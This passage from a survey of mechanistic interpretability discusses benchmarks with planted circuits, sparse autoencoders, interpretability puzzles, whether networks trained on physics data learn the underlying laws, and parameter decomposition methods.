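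The researchers tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. Each method scores every connection by how likely it is to belong to the circuit. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the planted circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect method gives 1.

ACDC works backwards from the output, removing each connection in turn and leaving it out if the removal makes little difference. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, the slopes that training also uses. Gradients can change quickly, so an improved version averages them over several points. ACDC and the improved version did best, with no statistically significant difference between them, and the original version of edge attribution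 patching did worst. A randomly chosen ACDC result would beat a randomly chosen result from the original version about 91 percent of the time.

That may have more to do with the networks than with the method. The researchers found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every replacement had exactly the right effect.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained another network with a planted circuit for the sentence-completion task, and there the original version did fairly well:

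| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Improved attribution patching, best version | 0.81 |
| Original attribution patching, three versions | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact measurement of each connection's effect | 0.28 |

Exact measurements of each connection's effect usually ranked planted connections below the others, which is strange because attribution patching only approximates those measurements. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. They ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests connections one at a time, which can miss their joint effects.

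The same method did very well on GPT-2, where nobody knows the true circuit. Mueller and colleagues measured how much the circuits it found differed in behaviour from the whole model, averaged over circuits of many sizes. It scored 0.02, where 0 is ideal and random circuits scored 0.75. So a method that is good at finding circuits that reproduce one model's behaviour can still be bad at finding the planted circuit in another. But the planted-circuit test used only one circuit, and random scores got 0.44 on it instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths there mean little.

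Researchers later competed to improve on these methods, using the same benchmark. Combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

### How natural are the planted circuits?

To address the complaint about unnatural weights, InterpBench compares the spread of weight values in three networks that compute the fraction of "x"s. On a scale where 0 means identical, the compiled network was 6.87 away from an ordinarily trained one, and the network with the planted circuit was 0.16 away. But this comparison ignores how the weights are arranged, so shuffling all of a network's weights would ruin the network without changing the figure.

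Better evidence comes from running ACDC on ordinary networks, networks with planted circuits, and compiled networks, removing whatever it rejected, and measuring the remaining accuracy at different settings. Averaged over five programs, the correlation with the ordinary networks' accuracy was 0.80 for networks with planted circuits and 0.57 for compiled ones.

The planted circuit may not always be the whole mechanism. If it is, replacing every part outside the circuit with its average activation should not reduce accuracy. In the 16 test networks, accuracy after this replacement ranged from zero to 100 percent. Accuracy was zero for the fraction program, where an output counts as wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more. Allowing errors of up to 0.25 raises accuracy to 84 percent, but that is a large margin for answers between 0 and 1.

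The researchers note that replacing many parts at once can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, and they expect realistic networks to have the same problem. When training 69 later networks, they replaced about half of the unassigned parts at once so that these parts couldn't act as backups for one another. The answer key for the original 16 networks is good but probably not perfect.

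### Planted features

Circuit-finding methods usually take a network's parts as given, so they don't help much when several features share the same neurons. Elhage and colleagues built toy models of this sharing, which is called superposition. The experimenters generate the features themselves, so they know exactly which ones are present in each input and can check whether a method recovers them from the activations.

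The most popular method for this job is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope the features on the list are the ones the first network uses.

In the pentagon of five features, a feature with value 1 causes false readings of about 0.31 on its neighbours. A simple sparse autoencoder calculates each feature's value with one weighted sum and a fixed cutoff. It needs a cutoff of at least 0.31 to ignore the false readings, but that cutoff also makes it miss a feature that is present with value 0.3.

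Sparse coding, an older family of methods, doesn't have this problem. It runs a separate search for each activation to find the smallest set of features that reproduces it. One feature fits exactly in both cases, with a value of 1 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The search takes more computation, so researchers replaced it with a single fixed calculation.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this shortcut makes sparse autoencoders systematically worse than sparse coding at recovering underlying factors when a network squeezes many of them into fewer dimensions. On this account, the activations still contain the information, but the fixed calculation fails to extract it.

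Results on real language models are also discouraging, though nobody planted the features there. Mueller and colleagues supposed that a model answering multiple-choice questions first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. If so, copying the features for "position" from one question to another should change the answer in a predictable way. On school science questions, using the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and averaging over its layers, this worked 54 percent of the time with features from a sparse autoencoder, 63 percent with plain neurons, and 76 percent with a method that uses the supposed variable to learn which directions to copy. The low score for autoencoders could partly reflect a wrong guess about the variable, but all the methods were tested with the same guess.

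Features that share neurons can sometimes be read from the weights. *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability* (ICLR 2026) studies small trained networks that compute logical expressions such as "A and B". Each feature has its own pattern of positive and negative weights across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. The researchers recovered these patterns by sorting the weights by sign, without using activations or an autoencoder, and gave what they call "complete mechanistic interpretations" of several networks. However, they knew which expressions the networks had learned to compute, and nobody has such a list for a language model.

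### A mechanism that may never have been there

Experimenters can also be wrong about which mechanisms they have planted. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a toy model to apply the ReLU function separately to each of 100 inputs, using only 50 neurons. They wanted a test case for methods that split a network's parameters into mechanisms. Their model had a lower loss than a network would have if it handled 50 inputs perfectly, using one neuron for each, and ignored the rest. It therefore seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition.

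*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, published in June 2025, gives a different explanation. The model's residual stream was noisy, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for other inputs. This had the same effect as changing the task from ReLU(x) to

ReLU(x) + Mx

where x is the list of inputs and M is a table that mixes them together. Nobody had intended to include M. The researchers separated the two terms and found that the model's advantage grew with the size of M and vanished when they removed it. The neurons had also lined up with the strongest patterns in M. The model therefore seems to have lowered its loss by dealing with the leaks, without finding a clever way to compute 100 functions.

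The title includes "probably" because the researchers had not fully reverse engineered the model. Other researchers have since argued that whether the model computes in superposition depends on the loss used in training, and that with a suitable loss it probably does.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) studied a different task, in which a network computes "A and B" for every pair of inputs (4,950 pairs for 100 inputs). Theorists had already designed circuits that do this with few neurons, but little research had tested whether training would produce them. Newgas describes the circuits that training produced as dense, whereas a compiled network consists mostly of zeros.

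### Puzzles for human solvers

Some researchers have set small networks as puzzles for other people, so solvers can't choose only the networks that suit their methods. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, set two in February 2023. For each, he trained a network on labels produced by a secret rule and asked solvers to find the rule and the network's mechanism. Two researchers working together solved the first, an image classifier. They spent about 24 working hours on each puzzle.

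The second network, a one-layer transformer, labelled pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 as true or false and was right for 98.6 percent of pairs. The solvers found that it combined the two numbers into two scores and answered "true" when both passed a threshold. This description matched 97.4 percent of its answers. But the scores came from what seemed to be memorised values for each number, and the solvers found no formula behind them. They argued that the network had learned the rough shape of the true and false regions and filled in the gaps, so nobody could recover Casper's rule from its weights.

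Casper accepted this as a solution, with a qualification. He also took it as evidence against the hope that networks contain neat programs. The network had reached high accuracy without learning the rule, so a researcher who judged explanations of its mechanism by whether they matched the rule would have rejected a good one.

A later solver thought the network was more orderly than this. If we draw the pairs as a grid, with one row for each first number, every row in Casper's labels is a single colour or switches colour once or twice. The later solver found neurons that each colour in one end of a row or the whole row. Four of the 1,024 neurons were enough to match 98.7 percent of the network's answers. The two accounts also differ on attention. The first solvers had replaced all eight attention patterns with their averages, which preserved 92.9 percent of the answers, and dismissed the rest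 as noise. The later solver averaged only six of the patterns and preserved 98.9 percent. Even so, the network seems to have learned only roughly where each row changes colour.

Jane Street, a trading firm, used a network that nobody had trained. Its designer had set every weight by hand, in about 2,500 layers, and it output 0 for almost every input. A student named Alex worked out the end of the network from its weights. For each of 16 whole numbers v, the last layers calculate

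ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1)

where t is a fixed target. The result is 1 if v equals t, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so its output is positive only if all 16 numbers match their targets.

The rest was much harder. Alex reduced about 2 million neurons to 75,000 by merging redundant ones, then used an automated logic solver to get down to 20,000 variables, but he still couldn't see what the network computed. He made progress by thinking about what the designer would have chosen. A good puzzle would need a function that is hard to run backwards, and the layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks. Both suggested a hash function, which turns text into a scrambled number of fixed length. Alex tried several common ones and found that MD5 gave the same numbers as the network.

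Alex then noticed that the network gave wrong results for inputs longer than 32 characters, and he matched its neurons to the steps of MD5 to find the cause. The designer hadn't known about this bug, so even a network built entirely by hand did not quite follow its specification. Alex solved the puzzle by trying pairs of English words until one produced the target. The crucial step had been guessing the designer's purpose, which can't be done for mechanisms produced by gradient descent because it has no purpose.

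More recent puzzles use trained networks again. David Bau's research group at Northeastern University began a monthly series in 2026. The April puzzle, Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), has two transformers that find the largest number in a list with 100 percent accuracy. The easier one reads single digits, while the harder one reads numbers up to 99 as separate tens and units, so it has to combine two digits before comparing numbers.

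The May puzzle, Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), is a 9,600-parameter transformer that counts the different symbols in a sequence of ten. This is awkward to do with attention because attention takes averages. A sequence with one "a" and nine "b"s has very different proportions from one with five of each, but the correct count for both is 2. One solver's write-up, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, confirms that the network was right for every possible count on a held-out test set.

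Entrants submit a notebook that explains the algorithm clearly and supports the explanation with plots. The organisers know the task and can check each experiment, but they trained these networks normally, so they have no planted mechanism to compare the explanations with.

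## Do networks trained on scientific data contain the scientific law?

Unlike a planted circuit, a known scientific law doesn't show how a network trained on data that follows the law works, because more than one account can predict the same data. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force, and either account can predict where a planet will be next month.

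Saying that a network "has learned" a law can mean that the network predicts correctly, that researchers can decode the law's quantities (such as a force) from its activations, or that the network uses those quantities to make its predictions. A quantity can be present in the activations without affecting the output.

### A mass on a spring

The simple harmonic oscillator describes a mass on a spring, a swinging pendulum and many other systems that return towards a resting point:

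ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0

Here x is the position, ẋ the velocity and ẍ the acceleration. The constant ω₀ sets how fast the mass swings, and γ sets how quickly friction damps the motion. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers to predict the next position and velocity from earlier ones. The transformers had one to five layers and 2 to 32 activations per sequence position. Each series had its own frequency and time step, which the transformer had to infer. They predicted accurately, even at frequencies outside the training range.

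For oscillators without friction, the researchers considered three textbook methods. All three use a small table, A, that turns the current position and velocity into their rates of change:

- A linear multistep method combines several earlier states and their rates of change. It needs the quantity AΔt, where Δt is the time step.
- A Taylor expansion starts from the latest state and adds corrections for its rate of change, the rate of change of that rate, and so on. It needs powers of AΔt.
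- The matrix exponential method multiplies the latest state by a single table, written e^(AΔt), and is exact for any time step.

Written out, the matrix exponential method is

new x = cos(ω₀Δt) · x + (1/ω₀) · sin(ω₀Δt) · v

new v = −ω₀ · sin(ω₀Δt) · x + cos(ω₀Δt) · v

where v is the velocity. Suppose ω₀ = 1, the mass starts at rest at x = 1, and the time step is a quarter of a cycle (about 1.57). The exact answer is x = 0 and v = −1. A Taylor expansion with only one correction gives x = 1 and v = −1.57, which is badly wrong. Some of the training series had time steps almost as long as a full cycle, so a rough approximation would not have been good enough.

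Each method needs a different intermediate quantity, so Kantamneni and colleagues looked for all three in the transformer's activations. They used linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to match a known quantity. They also did the reverse, predicting the activations from the quantity. They then replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and checked whether the transformer still did better than guessing the average.

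| Test | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in the quantity that the activations explain (best case) | 66% | 67% | 84% |
| Variance in the activations that the quantity explains (best case) | 42% | 53% | 78% |
| Transformers that still beat guessing after the replacement | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

Decoding alone would have been misleading, because the probes detected all three quantities, which are mathematically related. The matrix exponential, e^(AΔt), is the sum of all the terms in the Taylor expansion. When Kantamneni and colleagues built artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, the probes gave similar scores for the other two methods.

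The replacement test is better evidence of use. The researchers also calculated the activations for a different time step, inserted them, and checked whether the predictions changed accordingly. This worked best with the matrix exponential. They concluded that the transformers probably use this method, but they did not rule out others. For example, this rule is also exact:

next x = 2 · cos(ω₀Δt) · x − previous x

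It needs only one entry from the matrix exponential's table. Telling the two apart would require a finer test, or an analysis of the weights that multiply the stored values, which the study did not include.

A simpler experiment in the same study shows that being able to decode a quantity from a network doesn't mean the network uses it. Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers on pairs of numbers related by y = wx, with a different w for each series. The larger transformers encoded w clearly. But when the researchers altered the activations to set w to 0.5, the outputs changed as intended in only 4 of the 25 transformers. The intervention partly worked in 5 and failed in 16. One possible reason is that the task doesn't require w. If x = 0.2 goes with y = 0.1, a network can find the y for x = 0.4 either by calculating w = 0.5 and multiplying, or by doubling y because x has doubled.

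The account also explains much less once there is friction. For oscillators that swing while gradually coming to rest, the matrix exponential explained at most 16 percent of the variance in the activations, and all three quantities together explained less than a quarter. Yet transformers trained only on this kind of motion also predicted the motion of oscillators with so much friction that they never swing. The formulas for the two kinds of motion look quite different but come from the same equation. The transformers had therefore learned something general about the motion, but nobody has identified what it is.

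### Accurate orbits without the law of gravitation

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained the orbit-predicting transformer in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* on 10 million simulated solar systems. With 109 million parameters, it is far from tiny, but the law behind its data is simple and exactly known. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variance in the positions of planets it had not seen.

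The researchers then tested it with what they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to generalise from limited data in one way rather than another. Under Newton's laws, the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities make up a state that determines what happens next. If a network organises orbits by this state, it should treat orbits in similar states similarly after a little extra training on a new task (fine-tuning).

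The probe is easiest to follow in another of their experiments, where a walker moves along a row of five squares. Starting from square 1, the moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on square 2, so both sequences lead to the same state. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences. They do this for 100 random labellings and calculate two scores from the network's answers on other sequences:

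- Respecting state: how often two sequences that end in the same state get the same label.
- Distinguishing state: how often two sequences that end in different states get different labels.

Both scores are necessary because a network that always outputs 0 respects state perfectly. After rescaling, a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is uninformative. The transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, although its top prediction for the next move was always legal.

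The states of orbits vary continuously, so two of them are rarely identical. Vafa and colleagues instead measured how well the network's answer for one input predicts its answer for another:

I(x₁, x₂) = −min over h of the average over D of loss(h(m_D(x₁)), m_D(x₂))

Here m_D is the network after fine-tuning on dataset D, and h converts one answer into the other. For the orbits, h left the answer unchanged and the loss was the squared difference, so I is close to zero when the network gives two orbits similar answers across all the datasets. The researchers compared these values with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

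They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces. For our solar system, they supplied 1 percent of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They had scaled the forces along each orbit so that the largest was 1, so the transformer only had to get the direction and the inverse-square pattern right, without knowing any masses.

A larger test used 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the transformer's predicted forces. Five samples gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The search does work, since it found Newton's law all five times when given predictions from a model that received the true state. But the strange formulas are probably not laws that the transformer follows, because the search returns a formula for any set of numbers, including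 bad predictions.

One objection is that the positions may not contain enough information. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could hardly have learned to infer it. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by supplying two true force values from every test orbit. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses. For that transformer, the search returned m₁/eʳ, which is simpler but still wrong.

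The probe measures what a network learns easily, so a poor result doesn't prove that no force can be decoded from the activations. It is evidence that the network does not use Newton's state when it learns something new. Results from the board game Othello suggest that networks may instead keep enough information for their original task. Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves.

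### Changing the network to get Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the orbit transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of random starting numbers, so neighbouring bins were at first no more alike than distant ones. After training, a linear probe on these lists explained only about 86 percent of the variance in the true coordinates, which made the lists a poor basis for calculating distances, let alone forces.

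Liu and colleagues made three changes. They supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the transformer learned to cope with its own small errors. They also varied how many earlier positions it could use, which turned out to determine what they could decode:

| Positions available | Variance explained: forces | Variance explained: shape of the ellipse |
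|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |

The reason is visible in a standard approximation for short time steps:

next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + Δt² · acceleration

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. A transformer that receives only two positions has to compute the rest from the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow it. The longer history also gave more accurate predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between these networks by accuracy would therefore have selected the one that fits an ellipse, as in Kepler's account.

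This is a narrower success than learning Newton's law. Every orbit in the new data had the same sun, so the transformer never had to learn how force depends on mass. The evidence also comes from linear probes, which test whether the force can be decoded from the network's activations but not whether the network uses it. Decoding the force is less impressive given the approximation above, because if a network predicts accurately from two positions, subtracting the straight-line continuation from its prediction gives roughly the force. A probe could therefore be picking up the prediction itself.

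### Hidden states that a network does not copy

A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between unobserved states. At each step it produces a visible symbol, with probabilities that depend on its current state. Someone who builds such a model knows its states and all its probabilities, and can compare them with what a network learns.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) trained recurrent networks to produce sequences with the same statistics as several hidden Markov models. The networks it studied most closely have 150 hidden neurons and about 38,000 weights, and use the same ReLU update as ARC's second-largest networks. Their only input is 100 random numbers at each step.

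The simplest model has two states. One nearly always produces symbol 1, the other nearly always produces symbol 3, and the process has a 5 percent chance of switching at each step. When Torre and colleagues removed the noise, the network's activations always settled at a single point, so noise was not simply knocking the network between two resting points, one for each state, as might be expected. With the noise on, the activations moved around a loop. They lingered in two regions, each favouring a different symbol, and crossed quickly between them.

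The researchers traced the crossings to particular neurons. About 70 neurons, in two opposing groups, accumulate the random input. Each group excites a set of three "kick neurons", which stay silent in the slow regions and become active as a crossing begins. Silencing the kick neurons trapped the network in one region, and so did cutting off the noise they receive from the larger groups. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the network overshoot. Changing the noise that other neurons receive left the switching intact. These interventions are good evidence that the network uses this mechanism to switch.

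The mechanism doesn't match the true states one for one. With chains of three, four or five states, the networks did not form extra slow regions. They produced the intermediate mixtures of symbols from the same kind of loop, using different output weights. When the states had richer connections, the networks formed several loops joined together.

The random processes may also differ. In the two-state model, the chance of switching is 5 percent no matter how long the process has been in its current state. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as "quasi-periodic", which suggests that the time between its switches is more regular. Three of their four measures of success depend only on how often symbols occur and which symbol follows which, so they may not detect this difference. The fourth compares whole sequences but doesn't measure the time between switches separately.

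### A helix made of atomic nuclei

For atomic nuclei, the known law is only approximate. The binding energy of a nucleus is the energy needed to separate it into individual protons and neutrons. Physicists have estimated it since the 1930s by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid. With Z protons, N neutrons and A = Z + N, the formula is

E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + pairing term

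The first term grows with the volume of the drop. The second accounts for surface particles having fewer neighbours, and the third accounts for the electrical repulsion between protons. The fourth, the asymmetry term, penalises unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. The pairing term favours even numbers of each. Physicists fit the coefficients to measurements.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict binding energies and other properties of 3,363 nuclei from their numbers of protons (Z) and neutrons (N) alone. Their main network was two layers deep and 2,048 activations wide, so a table of weights between two layers of that width has about 4 million entries. The network learned a list of numbers for each possible Z and each possible N. When the researchers plotted these lists along the three directions in which the lists varied most,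 the points formed a helix.

This way of plotting data can produce waves even when the data contain none, so Kitouni and colleagues tested the helix by changing it and observing the predictions. Stretching it along its axis had an effect like increasing the volume term. Widening it made the predictions fall more steeply as Z and N moved apart, as a larger asymmetry term would.

*The DNA of nuclear models* (Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams, 2025), a follow-up, gave a more exact result for a simplified network that predicted only binding energies. When the researchers multiplied the radius of the helix by a chosen factor and kept the later layers fixed, the asymmetry term in the predictions changed by the same factor. The network therefore uses the helix, and the helix affects a known part of the formula.

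They also explained why a helix is useful. The asymmetry term depends mainly on the difference between Z and N. If Z and N are at angles ωZ and ωN around a circle, the angle between them is ω(Z − N), which stays the same when both numbers rise by one. The cosine of that angle is highest when Z = N and falls on both sides, much like −(Z − N)². Networks use circles in a similar way for modular addition, and Richardson and colleagues cite the pizza study for a way to do the calculation without multiplying.

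Kitouni and colleagues also trained a network without weight decay, and it reached somewhat comparable accuracy with a continuous curve that was not a helix. The helix therefore reflects weight decay, which keeps the weights small, as well as the physics of nuclei.

Kitouni and colleagues then compared patterns in the network's last hidden layer with terms from nuclear theory. One resembled the volume term and another the pairing term. A third had a staircase shape like a correction for "magic numbers" such as 50 and 82, at which nuclei are unusually stable. The output is a weighted sum of this layer's activations, so the patterns can contribute to it directly. But the researchers selected the matches from a larger collection based on similarity, and a smooth upward trend would resemble the volume term even if the network had learned nothing like the liquid-drop model.

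Richardson and colleagues found something more useful in the smaller patterns. To a good approximation, these corrections split into two separate parts:

correction ≈ f(Z) + g(N)

Physicists had published this observation in 1969, but it had been largely forgotten. Its prediction can be tested without a neural network. Suppose we want to correct a physics model's estimate for one nucleus, and we know the model's errors on neighbouring nuclei. Neighbours with the same Z or the same N should help because they share one part of the correction. Diagonal neighbours, which share neither Z nor N, should help less.

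The best physics model had a typical error of 279 keV (thousand electronvolts, a unit of energy). Correcting it with the nearest nuclei that share Z or N reduced the error to 175 keV, while using the diagonal neighbours reduced it only to 277 keV. A more careful version of the method reduced the error to 115 keV, compared with 130 keV for the original neural network. The regularity is in the measurements, so it would exist even if Richardson and colleagues had misread how the network works.

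### Networks that can be read as formulas

Some network designs make formulas easier to extract. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which Ziming Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, each connection has its own adjustable curve instead of a single weight, and the neurons only add up their inputs. After training, a researcher can try to replace each curve with a familiar function, such as a square or a logarithm.

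Newton's law of gravitation fits this design well. Leaving out the constant G, it can be written as

F = exp(log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 · log r)

This needs three curves applied to the inputs, an addition, and a fourth curve applied to the sum. For masses of 2 and 3 at a distance of 2, the sum is about 0.405 and its exponential is 1.5, which matches 2 × 3 / 2². If a researcher puts these four curves into a trained network and its outputs barely change, the formula describes the network's mechanism well. There is then little left to explain, because the curves are the network's parameters.

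That still doesn't show that the formula is the law behind the data. Suppose every distance in the training data lies between 1 and 1.1. Over that range, −2 · log r is almost a straight line, so a network could learn −2(r − 1) instead. The resulting force would be within 1 percent of the correct one throughout the training range, but at a distance of 3 it would be about a sixth of the correct value. Richardson and colleagues describe the same problem with real nuclei, where many proposed formulas are nearly indistinguishable over the small region where measurements exist.

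A formula fitted to an ordinary network's activations may describe neither the law nor the mechanism. Kitouni and colleagues ran symbolic regression on two patterns in their network's last hidden layer and combined the results into a formula for binding energy. Its typical error was about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the liquid-drop formula on the same nuclei. But it contains a sine wave in N and Z and the term 0.97ᴺ, and the researchers concede that it is harder to interpret than the liquid-drop formula.

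Building some of the law into the network makes the right formula easier to find. Vafa and colleagues point to an earlier network from which researchers did recover Newton's law of gravitation, after designing it to obey his laws of motion. Because the design guaranteed that the network would use a force, the network only had to learn from the data how that force depends on mass and distance.

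## Can a network's parameters be split into its mechanisms?

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network is fairly easy to read because each connection has its own curve. In an ordinary network, one weight may serve many computations, and one computation may use weights in several layers, so examining weights one at a time doesn't reveal the mechanisms. Parameter decomposition tries to separate the mechanisms by writing the network's parameters as a sum of parameter components. Each component is a full set of weights for the network, ideally mostly zeros, and is meant to capture one mechanism.

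Suppose a language model stores the fact that the sky is blue. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that a single component should hold this fact, even if the weights involved are spread over several layers. Removing the component should change the output when the model uses the fact, but not otherwise.

### Why not start from activations?

The most popular methods, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders, look for mechanisms in activations. A transcoder learns to imitate one of a network's multilayer perceptrons using a much wider one with only a few neurons active at a time. People can often interpret these neurons, but they belong to a different network with different weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes it hard to know which of the original weights to edit. It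 is also hard to know whether the imitation will still match the original on unfamiliar inputs.

Another problem is feature splitting. A transcoder with more neurons tends to replace one broad feature with several narrower ones. In the extreme case, it could have a separate neuron for every training example, which would tell us nothing about how the original network works. Researchers have also found it difficult to apply the same activation-based method to both perceptrons and attention modules.

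Parameter components avoid the mismatch, because any sum of them is a set of weights that the original network could have had. But a list of numbers can be written as a sum in endless ways, so the method needs rules for choosing one.

### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues set four:

- The components add up to the network's parameters.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
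- Removing the unneeded components, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the last requirement, the whole network could count as a single component. The third guards against invented components, such as a component K and its opposite, −K, which could be added without changing the sum. Removing both would be harmless, but removing only one would disrupt the network, so the pair fails the test.

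A small example shows how the requirements pick out a split. Suppose one of Elhage and colleagues' toy models of superposition squeezes three features into two dimensions and computes

output = ReLU(WᵀWx)

where x lists the three features, W is a table with two rows and three columns, and Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Let the columns of W point in three directions 120 degrees apart. We can split W into one component per column:

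| | W | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, −0.5, 0 | 0, 0, −0.5 |
| Bottom row | 0, 0.87, −0.87 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.87, 0 | 0, 0, −0.87 |

If only the first feature is present, with value 1, the network compresses (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0) and expands that to (1, −0.5, −0.5). The ReLU then sets the negative numbers to zero, which leaves (1, 0, 0). If we multiply component 2 by any number m₂ between 0 and 1, and component 3 by any such number m₃, the expanded list becomes (1, −0.5m₂, −0.5m₃), and the output is still (1, 0, 0). Only component 1 is therefore needed for this input, and we can partly or fully remove the other two in any combination.

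Splitting W into its two rows would also give components that add up to W. But an input containing only the second feature or only the third needs both rows. If each feature appears alone equally often, the network needs an average of 1.67 components with the row split and 1 with the column split, so the column split better meets the second requirement.

Each column component is also simple in a precise sense. It has rank one, which means that it is the product of a column of numbers, U, and a row of numbers, Vᵀ. Component 2 is the column (−0.5, 0.87) times the row (0, 1, 0). The row determines what the component reads (here, the second feature), and the column determines what it writes. In general, the goal is to find

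W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

where c numbers the components. There can be more of them than W has rows or columns, which is essential for networks in superposition. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a table into rank-one parts, would find at most two parts here.

### The attribution-based method

Braun and colleagues introduced the first of these methods in January 2025. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the components that have the largest estimated contributions, and trains them to reproduce the full network's output. Two other losses keep the sum of the components close to the original weights and push each component towards low rank.

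The method found components that closely matched the columns of W in two networks, one that squeezes five features into two dimensions and another that squeezes 40 into ten. But nobody had planted those columns as mechanisms. Braun and colleagues took them to be the true mechanisms because they add up to W, are simple, and are needed only when their own feature is present. The method optimises for the same properties, so the match shows that it can find a split with those properties, but not that such a split is the right one.

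The method found a component for each function in the model trained to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Removing a random half of the components usually made little difference as long as the ones for the active inputs stayed. Some components also helped compute a second function, and this happened more often when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

The method was impractical for larger networks. Every component was as big as the network, so 100 components took 100 times the memory. The researchers had to choose in advance how many components to keep, and the results were very sensitive to that number. Gradients can also give wrong estimates of the effect of completely removing a component.

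### Removing components at random

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed all three problems. Its method splits each table of weights into rank-one subcomponents, which researchers can later group into full components. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, each subcomponent takes 2,000 numbers to describe instead of a million.

The method no longer estimates contributions from gradients or keeps a fixed number of components. Small helper networks learn to predict each subcomponent's causal importance, g, for each input. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay, and a value of 0 means that any amount of it can go. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number, m, which can't be lower than g:

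m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) · r_c

W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ

Here r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. If g_c is 0.95, for example, the method removes at most 5 percent of that subcomponent. Two losses then pull in opposite directions:

reconstruction loss = D(output with W, output with W′)

minimality loss = Σ |g_c|ᵖ

D measures how much the two outputs differ, and p is a positive number. With only the reconstruction loss, the helpers could set every g to 1 and remove nothing, while with only the minimality loss, they would set every g to 0. Together, the losses keep g high only for subcomponents whose removal changes the output. In the three-feature example, the best g values for the input (1, 0, 0) are 1, 0 and 0, which give a reconstruction loss of 0 and a minimality loss of 1.

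The new method recovered the columns of W almost perfectly. In this table, a direction score of 1 means the components point in the same direction as the columns, and a length ratio of 1 means they are equally long.

| Toy model | Method | Direction | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Attribution-based | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Stochastic | 1.000 | 0.993 |
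| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Attribution-based | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Stochastic | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Bushnaq and colleagues also tested for feature splitting by inserting, between the two steps of each network, a table that passes its input through unchanged. In two dimensions, such a table requires two rank-one parts. The method used only two of its 20 available subcomponents, while the attribution-based method failed on this network.

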